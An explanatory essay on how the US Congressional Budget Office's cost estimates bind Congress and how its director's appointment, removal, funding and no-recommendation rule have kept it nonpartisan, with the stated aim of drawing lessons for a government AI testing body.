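# How the Congressional Budget Office Built Lasting Nonpartisan Credibility, and What a Government AI Testing Body Could Copy

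## What the Congressional Budget Office does and how its numbers bind Congress

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is the agency of the US Congress that projects the federal budget and estimates what bills would cost. It opened in 1975 and has fewer than 300 staff. It doesn't recommend policies, but its figures can stop a bill or lead sponsors to rewrite it. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, once said that the office "is God" on Capitol Hill because "policy lives and dies by CBO's word". Samuelson (2019) recalled the remark in *How the CBO became “God” in Washington’s budget battles*, written when the office's first director died.

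Legislators usually dislike being told that a bill they favour costs more than they promised, and members of both parties have attacked CBO's numbers. Yet the office has lasted fifty years and kept its reputation for impartiality. Its experience is useful to anyone designing a public body with a similar job, such as an AI testing body, which measures and reports what AI models can do and what risks they pose. The United States and the United Kingdom each have one. Some of their findings will displease ministers, legislators or companies, so their designers need to know whether the protections that worked for budget estimates would also work for AI testing.

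Much of CBO's standing comes from the conduct of its staff, but Congress also wrote rules that make its budget estimates matter. Without those rules, even a careful estimate would have little effect.

### A quarrel over withheld money

For half a century before the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) existed, the president had better budget information than Congress. The Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 required him to send Congress a comprehensive budget every year and created a Bureau of the Budget under his control, which became the Office of Management and Budget in 1971. According to CBO's own history, Congress had no way to set overall priorities, coordinate its spending and tax bills, or produce budget and economic information independently of the executive.

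Congress created CBO after a conflict with President Richard Nixon over impoundment, a president's refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated. Nixon threatened to withhold funds from programmes that did not fit his policies, and the conflict peaked in the summer of 1974. The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act became law that July. It set up procedures to control impoundment, gave Congress its own budget process, and created a Budget Committee in each chamber to run that process. It also created CBO to give the committees objective information. The office began work on 24 February 1975, the day Alice Rivlin became its director.

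Congress wanted its own figures because it was losing an argument with the White House. Placing the office inside the legislature protected it from presidential pressure but not from pressure by the parties in Congress, with whom it had to earn its standing. Brookings' *The Congressional Budget Office at middle age* credits the office's technically skilled hiring, its refusal to make recommendations, and its willingness to criticise overly optimistic presidential projections even when the president and the director came from the same party. It adds that the Budget Committees came to see a credible CBO as in their own interest.

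The law also ranks the committees and members that CBO serves. The chapter of the United States Code on the *Congressional Budget Office* (2024) says that CBO's "primary duty" is to the two Budget Committees. The committees that handle appropriations and taxes come next and can request whatever helps them do their work. Other committees and individual members are entitled to information that CBO has already compiled, and to further help only as far as is practicable or available.

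In March 2026 CBO's current director, Phillip Swagel, asked Congress for $76.3 million for fiscal year 2027, up from $74.75 million for 2026 (Swagel 2026, *The Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2027*). Pay and benefits account for 85 percent of the request. CBO then had 274 staff and expected to shrink to about 268, largely because an intrusion into some of its emails in autumn 2025 had raised its cybersecurity costs. The requested funding would bring staff to 285. In 2025 CBO produced 779 cost estimates for authorizing bills (those that create or change programmes) and 196 for appropriation bills, and it answered thousands of informal requests for help with drafts. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) reports that 419 members submitted 2,809 amendments to the annual defence bill alone for it to analyse, and that it nearly always has an estimate ready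 before a bill reaches the floor.

### Baseline, score and window

A cost estimate, or score, is the difference between two projections. Suppose a programme will cost 100 a year under current law, and a bill would raise that to 130. CBO measures the bill against the current-law projection, called the baseline, so the bill's score is 30 a year, or 300 over ten years.

Baselines change over time, so a bill can save money against the baseline without lowering current spending. If the programme will cost 110 in its fifth year under current law because the population is ageing, a bill that freezes spending at 100 saves 10 in that year. Its supporters can call this a saving, and its opponents can call it a cut.

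The usual baseline assumes that current law continues, including any expiry dates in it. The choice of baseline matters most for temporary measures. Suppose the extra 30 a year is already law but expires next year. Against a current-law baseline, extending it for a decade costs 300. Against a current-policy baseline, which assumes that expiring provisions continue, the same extension appears to cost nothing. The usual baseline also makes some exceptions to current law. The statute requires CBO to assume that certain expiring programmes and excise taxes continue, and to list them for the Budget Committees every year.

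The ten years are known as the budget window. The 1974 Act requires only five, but most recent budget plans have covered ten, according to *Enforceable Spending Allocations in the Congressional Budget Process* (2025) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Costs after the tenth year are left out of the total, so a bill's sponsors have a reason to delay costs until then, and some of the rules below exist to catch this.

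The law requires CBO to use the figures of a separate body, the Joint Committee on Taxation, for income, payroll, estate and excise taxes, so the "CBO score" of a tax bill is largely that committee's work. A score measures only effects on the budget, so a vaccine programme that saves many lives can have the same score as a programme that saves none. Brookings attributes this narrow scope to the office's mandate.

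### Spending limits and points of order

The rules that give the score its force begin with the budget resolution, a plan that the House and Senate adopt together. It is not a law, and the president does not sign it. The fiscal year 2026 resolution, described in the Congressional Research Service's *S.Con.Res. 33* (2026), set out spending of about $5.5 trillion and revenue of $4.2 trillion for that year, along with totals for each year through 2035.

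Totals that large don't limit any particular committee, so the Act divides them among the committees with power over spending. Each committee's ceiling is called a "302(a) allocation", after the section that requires it. The Appropriations Committees, which fund most agencies a year at a time, get a ceiling for one year and split it among their 12 subcommittees. Committees in charge of continuing programmes such as Medicare get one figure for the first year and another for the whole budget window. Most of that second figure is the baseline, which is what the programmes will cost if Congress does nothing.

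In the example, the committee's ceiling for the programme is 1,000, equal to the baseline. Its bill scores at 300, which would put the committee 300 over its limit, so section 302(f) of the Act forbids either chamber to consider it. The committee can find 300 of savings elsewhere in its jurisdiction, shrink the expansion, start it later so that fewer costly years fall inside the window, or persuade the chamber to waive the rule.

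Congress enforces its budget rules only when a member raises a formal objection, called a point of order. If nobody does, a bill that breaks the rules can pass unchanged. Once a senator objects, any senator may move to waive the rule. Waiving the main budget rules takes three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 votes. If the waiver fails and the presiding officer upholds the objection, an amendment is struck, while a whole bill goes back to committee.

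On 30 June 2025, for example, during debate on that year's large tax and spending bill, a senator objected that an amendment would push the Banking Committee over its allocation. The amendment's sponsor moved to waive the rule, but the motion failed with 47 votes in favor. The presiding officer then sustained the objection, which blocked the amendment.

The 60-vote threshold is itself a rule of Congress, and it lapsed for almost seven months. The threshold for several of these waivers expired on 30 September 2025, after which a simple majority could set aside the committee ceilings. Section 4107 of the 2026 budget resolution restored it permanently. The service's updated *S.Con.Res. 33* (2026) confirms that the Senate adopted the resolution on 23 April and that the House had agreed to it by the end of the month.

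The barrier is always low in the House, because the majority usually brings a major bill to the floor under a special rule written for that bill, which can waive budget objections in advance. CBO's numbers constrain Congress most in the Senate, where one party rarely holds 60 seats.

Pay-as-you-go rules limit what bills can add to the deficit, whichever committee is responsible. The Senate's version, as the Senate Budget Committee summarises it, bars tax bills and bills on continuing programmes that would create or increase a deficit. The test applies to the current year, the year being budgeted for, and the five-year and ten-year totals. A companion rule prohibits legislation that would add more than $5 billion to the deficit in any of the four decades after those ten years. Under pay-as-you-go, the bill in the example needs 300 of offsetting savings or new revenue. But a majority that plans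 to borrow can exempt itself. The 2026 resolution, for example, lets the chair of the Senate Budget Committee adjust the pay-as-you-go ledger to make room for the bill the resolution was designed to produce.

### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

That bill was to be passed through reconciliation, the procedure in which CBO's numbers have their greatest effect. Most legislation in the Senate needs 60 votes to end debate, but debate on a reconciliation bill is limited to 20 hours, so the bill can pass with a simple majority. Between 1980 and February 2026, Congress considered 29 reconciliation bills and enacted 24, including the tax laws of 2001, 2003, 2017 and 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026).

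To use the reconciliation shortcut, Congress must first set budget targets. In the budget resolution, it gives each chosen committee a sum of money and a period. In April 2026 it instructed the committees for homeland security and for the judiciary, in each chamber, to write legislation adding no more than $70 billion apiece to deficits over ten years. The resolution cannot dictate which policies the committees choose. Staff draft a provision, obtain an estimate, and revise the draft if it misses the target or breaks a rule. Critics sometimes find it suspicious that a finished bill's score exactly matches the figure its sponsors announced. Brookings explains that the sponsors kept adjusting the text until the two matched.

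The Senate then applies the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia. In 1985 he complained that a single reconciliation bill contained 122 items unrelated to its budgetary purpose. His rule lets any senator object to "extraneous" material. A successful objection removes the offending section, line or even word and leaves the rest of the bill in place. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) sets out six tests for extraneous material, some of which depend much more on cost estimates than others.

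| A provision is extraneous if it… | Does a cost estimate settle the matter? |
|---|---|
| changes neither spending nor revenue | Usually |
| raises spending or cuts revenue when its committee has missed its target | Yes |
| lies outside the committee's jurisdiction | No |
| has budget effects "merely incidental" to its other effects | Only in part |
| adds to deficits after the window, without offsets in the same title of the bill | Yes, though CBO typically gives a direction and no amount |
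| changes Social Security's retirement, survivors or disability programmes | No |

A committee that misses its savings target even slightly can lose provisions from its bill. In 1996 the Senate Finance Committee had instructions to save $36.578 billion in fiscal year 2002 through its part of a welfare reform bill. A CBO table showed savings of $35.697 billion, about $881 million, or 2.4 percent, short of the target. Because of that gap, senators could object to every provision in the committee's part of the bill that raised spending or cut revenue, and Senator Trent Lott did so to remove a section that increased Medicaid spending.

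The test for deficits beyond the window has shaped much larger laws. In the 2017 tax act, Congress cut both corporate and individual income taxes. It paired the corporate rate cut with other changes that raised enough revenue to cover it in later years, and made it permanent. It did not find sufficient offsets for the individual rate cuts, which applied to millions of households, so it made those cuts temporary.

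A large CBO estimate does not guarantee that a provision can stay in a reconciliation bill. The Senate Parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, must still judge whether the budget effect is incidental to the policy. In 2015 House Republicans used reconciliation to try to repeal the requirement that most Americans hold health insurance. Repealing it together with the matching requirement on employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years. The Parliamentarian concluded that even this sum was incidental to a policy covering some 270 million people. The Senate instead kept the requirement and cut the penalty for ignoring it to zero, which she accepted as a budgetary change. The Parliamentarian reached a similar conclusion about a $15 minimum wage in 2021, although CBO had estimated that a nearly identical bill would add $76.9 billion to deficits over ten years.

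According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process*, senators raised 83 points of order under the Byrd rule across 23 reconciliation bills from late 1985 to the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, and the chair sustained 73 in whole or in part. Sixty of 69 attempts to waive the rule failed. These figures probably understate its effect, because Senate staff now review drafts with the Parliamentarian before debate, in a session they call the "Byrd bath", and remove or rewrite provisions that look vulnerable. Provisions removed at that stage leave no record of a vote.

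A high CBO score can also delay a bill without a point of order. In August 2026, the Louisiana Republican Bill Cassidy, lead sponsor of a bipartisan bill against hepatitis C, said its high score was holding it up in the Senate, according to Roll Call's *Cassidy’s hepatitis C bill delayed over CBO score* (2026). Sponsors may prefer to blame the score rather than a lack of support, but Cassidy chaired the Senate's health committee, had called the bill a priority, and treated the score as an obstacle he had to get past.

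### Who has the last word

By law, CBO only advises the Budget Committees, which decide the estimates used for these points of order, so CBO has no veto. Under Section 312 of the Budget Act, spending and revenue levels for these points of order rest on "estimates made by the Committee on the Budget" of the chamber concerned. CBO's own governing statute likewise provides that the Budget Committees "shall determine all estimates" used in scoring points of order.

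In practice, "the committee" means its chair. Budget Counsel's *Congressional Budget Act of 1974*, an annotated edition of the Act, explains that a literal reading would require the House committee to meet and vote whenever a budget question arose on the floor. The House considered this impractical, so it let the chair speak for the committee from the start and later wrote that custom into its rules. The Senate's presiding officer likewise relies on the Budget Committee chair for the budgetary effects of a reconciliation bill. That chair is a senior member of the majority party and often supports the bill.

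CBO's figures usually bind Congress because the Budget Committee chairs usually adopt them. In September 2022, for instance, the Senate chair revised eight committees' allocations to reflect CBO's cost estimates for the Inflation Reduction Act. But a chair can decide otherwise. In 2025, the Senate chair measured an extension of the 2017 tax cuts against a current-policy baseline, despite a Democratic appeal recorded in the Congressional Record (2025).

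Section 312 lets the majority choose its own number when an independent one matters most. This is arguably a design flaw, but it may also protect CBO, because a majority that can overrule an estimate has less reason to get rid of the estimators. CBO can still publish its figure after being overruled, and the chair then has to defend a different one to opponents who have both. This protection is political, so it depends on enough members caring about the difference.

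## How the director is chosen and removed, and who controls the office's money

The Budget Committee chairs, who can overrule CBO's estimates, also choose its director in practice, though the law gives them only an advisory role. The law gives the director very little protection against dismissal and leaves the office dependent on Congress for its money every year. CBO's independence is therefore hard to explain from its statute alone.

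### The appointment law

Under section 601 of Title 2 of the U.S. Code, the director is appointed jointly by the Speaker, who leads the majority in the House, and the President pro tempore of the Senate, by custom the longest-serving senator of the majority party. They must first consider recommendations from both Budget Committees but need not accept them. The Senate does not vote on the choice, and the president has no part in it. The president does nominate the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Donald Trump picked a deputy director of his own budget office for that post. Days earlier, *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) reported the collapse of the procedure that should have given him at least three names from a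 bipartisan panel.

The Speaker and the President pro tempore must choose the director "without regard to political affiliation and solely on the basis of his fitness" for the job. The statute does not define fitness, require a degree or experience, or exclude former party staff. It also does not say who should judge whether the two leaders have complied, so critics of a bad appointment would have no obvious way to enforce the clause.

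The director's term lasts four years and ends on 3 January of the year before a presidential election. The midterm elections, which fill the whole House and a third of the Senate, take place two months earlier, so the choice of the next director falls to a newly seated Congress. The term also spans a presidential election, so a director who starts under one president often finishes under another. Someone who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the current term. The leaders can reappoint a director any number of times.

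When a term runs out, the director may stay until the two leaders appoint a successor. This keeps the post filled, but it puts the director in a weak position because the leaders can agree on a replacement on any day. During a term, only a resolution of the House or the Senate can remove the director.

Under the statute, "The Director may be removed by either House by resolution." Neither chamber needs the other's agreement, and the clause requires no misconduct or hearing. Congress could keep this power because CBO only advises. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

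### The first director and the custom of taking turns

The statute has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the House and the Senate, and they disagreed over the first appointment. In 1974 each Budget Committee ran its own search, with interviews, hearings and a vote. The Senate committee chose Alice Rivlin, an economist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation. The House committee chose Sam Hughes, the deputy head of the audit agency and a former official of the president's budget office. In the Miller Center's oral history *Interview with Alice Rivlin* (2014), Rivlin recalled that both candidates were plausible and that neither committee would give way for months. She occasionally called Edmund Muskie, who chaired the Senate committee, and offered to withdraw, but he told her not to.

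The deadlock ended by accident. Wilbur Mills lost his post as chair of the House's tax-writing committee after a scandal involving a stripper named Fanne Foxe and Washington's Tidal Basin. Al Ullman left the chair of the House Budget Committee to replace him, and Brock Adams took over from Ullman. Adams had played no part in the search and felt no commitment to Hughes, so he told Muskie he would accept Rivlin. Rivlin said for the rest of her life that she owed her job to Foxe, including in a speech that Brookings published as *40th Anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office*.

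The delay did some damage. By the time Rivlin took office in February 1975, both Budget Committees had hired their own analysts, and some of those analysts wondered whether they could do CBO's job themselves. Rivlin started with four colleagues, and they had until 30 June to hire a staff and publish an economic report.

Rivlin said Congress never ran two rival searches again. The committees' chairs now take turns leading the search, and both write to the Speaker and the President pro tempore to recommend a candidate. Pete Domenici, the Senate chair, put forward Dan Crippen in 1999, and Jim Nussle, the House chair, put forward Douglas Holtz-Eakin in 2003. No statute or chamber rule contains this custom, so the Congressional Research Service pieced it together from news reports for a 2019 study of the director's appointment and tenure. Those reports suggest that the leaders have always accepted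 the recommended candidate.

The minority party also has some say, though again only by custom. In 2019 the two chairs and the senior minority member of each committee considered candidates over several weeks, according to Roll Call's *Sources* (2019). Michael Enzi, a Wyoming Republican, led the Senate's search. The group included John Yarmuth, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, and Bernie Sanders, the senior member on the Democratic side of the Senate committee.

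Because the custom is unwritten, people can disagree about how to apply it, as they did in 2014 when Douglas Elmendorf's term was ending. The House had led the search in 2009, when Elmendorf was first appointed to finish the term Peter Orszag had left early. The Senate had led when Congress reappointed him in 2011. House aides concluded that it was the House's turn, but some on the Senate side argued that a reappointment did not use up a turn, so the next choice was still theirs. Roll Call's *GOP Mulls Next CBO Director* (2014) described the dispute before it was settled. Republicans were about to control both chambers, so the dispute was between the House and the Senate rather than between the parties. The House won, and its new Budget Committee chair, Tom Price, took the lead in choosing Keith Hall.

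### What ten directors have in common

The Congressional Research Service's study also covers the earlier careers of all ten directors.

| Director | In office | Earlier posts |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Rivlin | 1975–1983 | Assistant secretary for health, education and welfare under Johnson; Brookings |
| Rudolph Penner | 1983–1987 | Chief economist of the White House budget office under Ford; American Enterprise Institute |
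| Robert Reischauer | 1989–1995 | Deputy director of CBO; Urban Institute |
| June O'Neill | 1995–1999 | Baruch College; American Enterprise Institute |
| Dan Crippen | 1999–2003 | Aide to the Republican Senate leader Howard Baker; adviser to Reagan |
| Douglas Holtz-Eakin | 2003–2005 | White House economist under George W. Bush; Syracuse University |
| Peter Orszag | 2007–2008 | White House economic posts under Clinton; Brookings |
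| Douglas Elmendorf | 2009–2015 | White House and Treasury posts under Clinton; Federal Reserve; Brookings |
| Keith Hall | 2015–2019 | Head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics; White House economist under George W. Bush |
| Phillip Swagel | since 2019 | Assistant Treasury secretary under George W. Bush; University of Maryland |

At least eight of the ten directors had worked in a presidential administration. Party has clearly mattered in the choice. All six directors appointed since 1999 had served a president from the same party as the chairs who led the search. Despite the instruction to ignore political affiliation, chairs have still looked among people they know and broadly agree with.

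No law requires the director to hold a doctorate, but Congress has looked for expertise. Roll Call noted in 2014 that every director until then had a doctorate, all in economics except Crippen's, which was in public policy. Hall and Swagel, who came later, are also economists with doctorates. G. William Hoagland, a former Republican budget aide who was under consideration in 2014, thought the director needed a doctorate in economics because so many of the staff have advanced degrees. He also said he fell short of the stature of earlier directors.

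The search of 2014 and 2015 is a fair test of whom a majority picks when it can choose alone, since Republicans controlled both chambers and needed no Democratic votes. Their list of more than a dozen names included academic economists such as N. Gregory Mankiw and Katherine Baicker of Harvard. It also included the chief economist of the Senate committee's Republican staff, the Republican policy director of the House tax committee, and an economist at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. They chose Hall, who had run the government's main agency for labour statistics. One case proves little, but here Republicans chose someone with a record in official statistics over party employees.

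Several directors have been appointed with support from both parties, which is better evidence of competence than a doctorate. Kent Conrad, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, led Elmendorf's reappointment in 2011, just after Republicans had won the House. Elmendorf was a Democrat, but Paul Ryan, the new Republican chair of the House committee, and Speaker John Boehner supported the reappointment. In 2019 Yarmuth and Enzi together announced the appointment of Swagel, a former Bush official who was then a visiting scholar at the conservative American Enterprise Institute. Yarmuth said he was confident that Swagel would continue the office's nonpartisan work, according to Roll Call's *Swagel officially chosen for CBO director, replacing Hall* (2019).

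Officials from both parties backed Swagel's second appointment. In July 2023 Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker, and Patty Murray, the Democratic President pro tempore, reappointed him on the joint recommendation of the two Budget Committee chairs, the Republican Jodey Arrington and the Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse. In the House Budget Committee's *Phillip Swagel Reappointed as Director of Congressional Budget Office* (2023), Whitehouse called him "a fair arbiter when scoring bills" and hoped the office would analyze the costs of climate change, while Arrington hoped it would warn about the national debt.

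In each of these three cases, different parties controlled the House and the Senate, so neither party could appoint a director alone. Joint appointment works as a bipartisan check only when control is split this way. When one party holds both chambers, its two leaders can appoint whomever they like, and only custom and the fear of embarrassment restrain them.

Requiring two leaders to agree also makes delay more likely. Penner left in April 1987, and Congress did not fill the post until March 1989, when more than half of the four-year term had passed. Edward Gramlich and then James Blum ran the office as acting directors for those nearly two years. After Holtz-Eakin resigned in December 2005, his deputy Donald Marron was acting director for just over a year. Including three shorter gaps, acting directors had run the office for about three years in total by 2019.

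Directors have often stayed in office after their terms expired, covering the gap before the next appointment. Rivlin stayed for nearly eight months in 1983, and Hall for about five in 2019. Swagel's first term ended on 3 January 2023, the date given in the House Budget Committee Democrats' *Phillip Swagel to Succeed Keith Hall* (2019), and he worked for almost seven more months before his reappointment. The office kept producing estimates throughout these periods. Its daily work evidently depends more on permanent staff than on the director, though an acting director, or one awaiting reappointment, may find it harder to resist pressure from an angry committee chair.

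### A removal power that Congress has never used

Neither chamber has ever passed a resolution to remove a CBO director. The closest thing to an early attempt came from Ronald Reagan's administration, early in his presidency. Philip Joyce, a public policy professor who wrote a history of CBO, described it at an event included in Brookings' *The Congressional Budget Office at 40* (2015). The administration found Rivlin's figures inconvenient and wanted her gone, but Domenici, a fellow Republican who by then chaired the Senate Budget Committee, refused. Joyce added that similar things had happened on a number of other occasions, mostly behind the scenes, so the public record probably understates how often directors have come under threat.

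Rivlin's oral history helps explain why Domenici, a Republican senator, would protect her from a Republican White House. Late in 1981 she took the chief economists of the two Budget Committees to see David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, to compare economic assumptions before the next budget. Afterward, Domenici and the Senate committee's senior Democrat, Ernest Hollings, summoned her and shouted at her for having gone. They feared that CBO would collude with the White House, or would at least appear to. They accepted her explanation that she had only exchanged information, but told her they could not defend the visit to their colleagues. Both senators cared more about having figures that did not come from the president than about party.

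Rivlin later ran President Bill Clinton's budget office, where she found it much harder to say what the analysis showed. At CBO she could tell each party that the law required her to be nonpartisan, and pressure from one side offset pressure from the other. In the White House she answered to one politician, who had appointed her.

This rivalry between Congress and the president does less to protect a director from Congress. In early 2021, CBO's deficit estimate for the $15 minimum wage angered some Democrats. *Mother Jones* reported that Senate Democratic aides had circulated a list of possible replacements for Swagel. A House Budget Committee spokeswoman denied that the committee had discussed replacing him, according to The Hill's *House Budget Committee 'not considering' firing CBO director*, and the idea went no further.

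The next attempt to remove Swagel came from his own side, when Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, introduced a resolution on 15 January 2026 to dismiss him with immediate effect. The resolution, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), is one sentence long and gives no reasons. It had no co-sponsors and was referred to the House Budget Committee. In June, the legislative tracking site BillTrack50 still listed that referral as the last action.

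Either chamber can dismiss the director, but the leaders of both must agree on a replacement. During a vacancy the deputy director, whom the dismissed director chose, takes charge. If the House majority removed a director while the other party held the Senate, the Senate's President pro tempore could keep the deputy in charge by refusing every name the Speaker proposed. A party that controlled both chambers would not face this obstacle. A Senate minority could probably stall a removal resolution by prolonging debate, but the House majority can bring one to a vote whenever it likes.

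A chair who dislikes a director can more easily wait for the term to end. Elmendorf had admirers in both parties in 2014, but Republicans did not keep him. National Review, a conservative magazine, relayed a report that they wanted their own person in the job and wanted CBO to adopt "dynamic scoring", which counts a policy's effect on economic growth and therefore on tax revenue. The magazine's writer doubted that a new director would produce wildly different estimates.

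Hall, the person they chose instead, served one term. He wanted another, but Enzi, also a Republican, passed him over. One person familiar with the matter told Roll Call that Enzi had grown dissatisfied with how well the office under Hall kept him informed. Enzi's office did not comment. No evidence has emerged that Hall lost the job because of the office's estimates, although members of his own party attacked them when Republicans tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act during his term. As he left, he took what Government Executive's *Incoming and Outgoing Congressional Budget Office Chiefs Praise Staff for Independence* (2019) called "an unusual shot at Republican lawmakers".

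Only four of the ten directors have been reappointed: Rivlin, Reischauer, Elmendorf and Swagel. A director who wants reappointment has a reason to please the Budget Committee chairs near the end of the four-year term. A single long term without renewal would remove that reason, but it would also keep a poor director in office longer.

### An appropriation every year

Congress also controls CBO's money. Section 601 authorises "such sums as may be necessary" for the office, which sets no upper limit but provides no funds. The money comes from the appropriation that Congress passes for its own branch each year. The director submits a written budget request, then defends it before the appropriations subcommittees that handle that bill.

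Congress does not always give the office what it asks for. For fiscal year 2026 Swagel asked for $75.8 million, an increase of 8.2 percent. Congress provided $74.75 million, but $2.75 million of that was for cybersecurity, which was not in the original request and was added after the intrusion into the office's emails. That left about $72 million for the work CBO had priced at $75.8 million. Of the 11 new posts Swagel proposed for 2027, four would speed up analysis of defence and of programmes for people on low incomes, which members often request.

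Members can attach conditions to the money. The House Appropriations Committee, for example, directed CBO to report any trouble getting data from other agencies. CBO may need permission even for small matters. In his testimony for 2027, Swagel again asked for authority to help employees with childcare costs, and supplied wording for the bill. By statute, the office also needs approval from one committee in each chamber to equip itself with up-to-date computers.

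The director has much more freedom in deciding whom to employ. The statute lets the director hire staff and set their pay, and requires that they, like the director, be chosen for fitness and without regard to party. Rivlin had to defend this rule at first. Members of Congress sent her constituents' résumés and asked her to consider them. She replied with a polite letter and hired perhaps two or three of the applicants, who were exceptionally well qualified. The members did not much mind, because they could tell the constituent that they had passed the résumé on. Muskie and Henry Bellmon, the senior Republican on his committee, told their colleagues that CBO would hire on merit. Once members had accepted that, she said, the job became fairly easy.

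Congress's power over the office's budget is in some ways a greater threat to the office than its power to remove the director. Members must vote openly on that single question to dismiss a director, but they can shrink the office through a few lines in a long spending bill, as some House Republicans tried to do in 2017. A budget cut also weakens the staff directly, whereas dismissing the director leaves them in place.

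Rivlin argued in her anniversary speech that CBO had survived because Congress needed its own figures to use its constitutional power to tax and spend. She doubted that either party in either chamber wanted to rely on the president's figures again. Her argument explains the office's survival well but is weaker on its candour, since a majority could want its own budget office and still prefer one that gave welcome answers.

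### The vacancy of January 2027

Swagel's second term ends on 3 January 2027, the day the new Congress convenes. Democrats will then control both chambers, and CBS News' *These Massachusetts Democrats are set to chair powerful congressional committees in 2027* profiles some of the incoming chairs. By early December 2026 there was no public word of a successor or another term for Swagel. No director has been appointed three times. If the new leaders appoint no one, he can stay on, as he did in the first half of 2023.

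It is unclear whether the House or Senate committee should lead the 2027 search. The Senate led in 2019, so the next turn belonged to the House, but in 2023 the two chairs recommended Swagel jointly. The Senate leads in 2027 if that counted as the House's turn, but the House leads if a reappointment does not use up a turn, as some in the Senate argued in 2014. Democrats will have to settle this among themselves. In 2023 McCarthy, a Republican, and Murray, a Democrat, needed each other's agreement, but the next two leaders will both be Democrats and will not need any Republican to agree.

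## The rule against recommending policy

CBO does not tell Congress which policies to adopt. Alice Rivlin made that decision when she set up the office in 1975, and any director could reverse it without a change in the law, including whoever leads CBO after January 2027. In *Testimony on oversight of the Congressional Budget Office*, Rivlin (2018) called the decision her most important contribution to CBO's nonpartisan credibility. She said the office would offer options if Congress asked for them, but it "would not presume to tell Congress what to do".

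### A decision that the law left open

Rivlin described the standard behind the rule in a memo to her senior staff on 5 January 1976, part of which CBO has published. She wrote that the office "must be, and must be perceived to be, an objective, nonpartisan, professional organization" and that its publications had to be "free of any partisan tinge". An office could meet that standard and still make recommendations, as auditors do. That May, Rivlin went further and told Congress that CBO's role was analytical and that it took no position for or against spending and tax proposals.

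The U.S. Code's list of CBO's tasks, *Duties and functions*, neither forbids recommendations nor calls for them. It requires the office to give committees "information" and to produce a yearly report with "alternative levels" of revenue and spending and a discussion of national budget priorities, including how different ways of dividing the money would "meet major national needs". The repeated word "alternative" suits an office that lays out choices, but a different director could have read the passage about national needs as an invitation to give advice. Philip Joyce, the historian of CBO, said at the Brookings anniversary event that laws are seldom clear on specifics, whereas Rivlin had a very clear idea of the organisation she wanted.

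CBO says it makes no policy recommendations because policy choices involve value judgments that it "does not and should not make." It lists this rule alongside other safeguards, such as limits on its employees' political activities and financial interests.

### Where the line runs

To see what the rule allows, suppose a federal flood insurance programme pays out more in claims than it collects in premiums. An office could report on it in three ways.

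| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Finding | Under current law, claims will exceed premiums by $10 billion over ten years, mainly because owners of older houses pay less than the expected cost of insuring them. |
| Options | Charging all owners the full expected cost would save $8 billion and add about $900 a year to the average premium on an older house. Refusing cover to houses that have flooded three times would save $3 billion and leave 40,000 owners uninsured. |
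| Recommendation | Congress should charge all owners the full expected cost, because taxpayers should not subsidise homes in places that flood. |

Anyone who disputes the finding needs better figures on claims or premiums. The options rest on more estimates, so there is more to dispute, but the dispute is still about what would happen. A member of Congress can accept every figure and still reject the recommendation because they believe taxpayers should share the risk. CBO publishes findings and options but does not make recommendations.

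### One entry, on the tobacco tax

CBO publishes the options in volumes every few years. The ideas come from bills, presidents' budgets, congressional offices, federal agencies and private groups. CBO's *Options for Reducing the Deficit* (2024) contains 76 options: 27 for benefit programmes and other continuing spending, 17 for annual appropriations and 32 for revenue. Some titles read like orders, such as "Stop Building Ford Class Aircraft Carriers" and "Impose a 5 Percent Value-Added Tax". CBO therefore warns readers that including an option implies neither approval nor disapproval.

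The 2018 edition had 121 options and a fuller format. Each entry gave the estimated savings, the basis of the estimate, the largest uncertainties, and some arguments for and against the change (Hall, 2018, *Director's Statement on CBO's Latest Volume of Budget Options*). A typical entry is CBO's *Increase the Excise Tax on Tobacco Products by 50 Percent*.

It begins with the existing taxes, including a federal tax of about $1.01 a pack on cigarettes. The option would raise that to about $1.51, increase the federal tax on other tobacco products by half, and close gaps between the rates on different products. For example, pipe tobacco was taxed at $2.83 a pound and roll-your-own tobacco at $24.78, and the option would first make those two rates equal.

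CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the higher tobacco tax would reduce deficits by $42 billion from 2019 to 2028, nearly all of it through higher revenue. They allowed for people smoking less, which would reduce the number of packs taxed, and for the lower business and individual income that would follow from the tax. They also accounted for better health. Healthier people cost federal health programmes less each year, but they live longer and draw health and retirement benefits for more years. CBO expected the cost of those extra years of benefits to exceed the annual savings eventually, leaving federal spending higher than under current law. It said the estimate was uncertain because it relied on how smokers had responded to past tax changes.

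CBO then gave two arguments for the tax and one against. The first was that smokers, especially teenagers, may underestimate how addictive and harmful tobacco is, and the higher tax would cut smoking rates by roughly 3 percent. CBO added that studies differ on whether people underestimate the risks. The second was that smoking also harms other people, such as those made ill by secondhand smoke, though CBO noted that cities can protect non-smokers by banning smoking in restaurants and offices. The argument against the tax was that it takes a larger share of earnings from poorer families.

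CBO offered no view on whether a 3 percent fall in smoking justifies a heavier burden on poorer families, and it put no value on the extra years of life. This is normal for the office. Burman, who spent nine years there as an analyst, writes in *Happy Birthday, CBO! You're A Great Role Model!* that its documents never have a conclusions section and that reviewers check drafts for any hint of bias. He found the process "laborious and sometimes exasperating".

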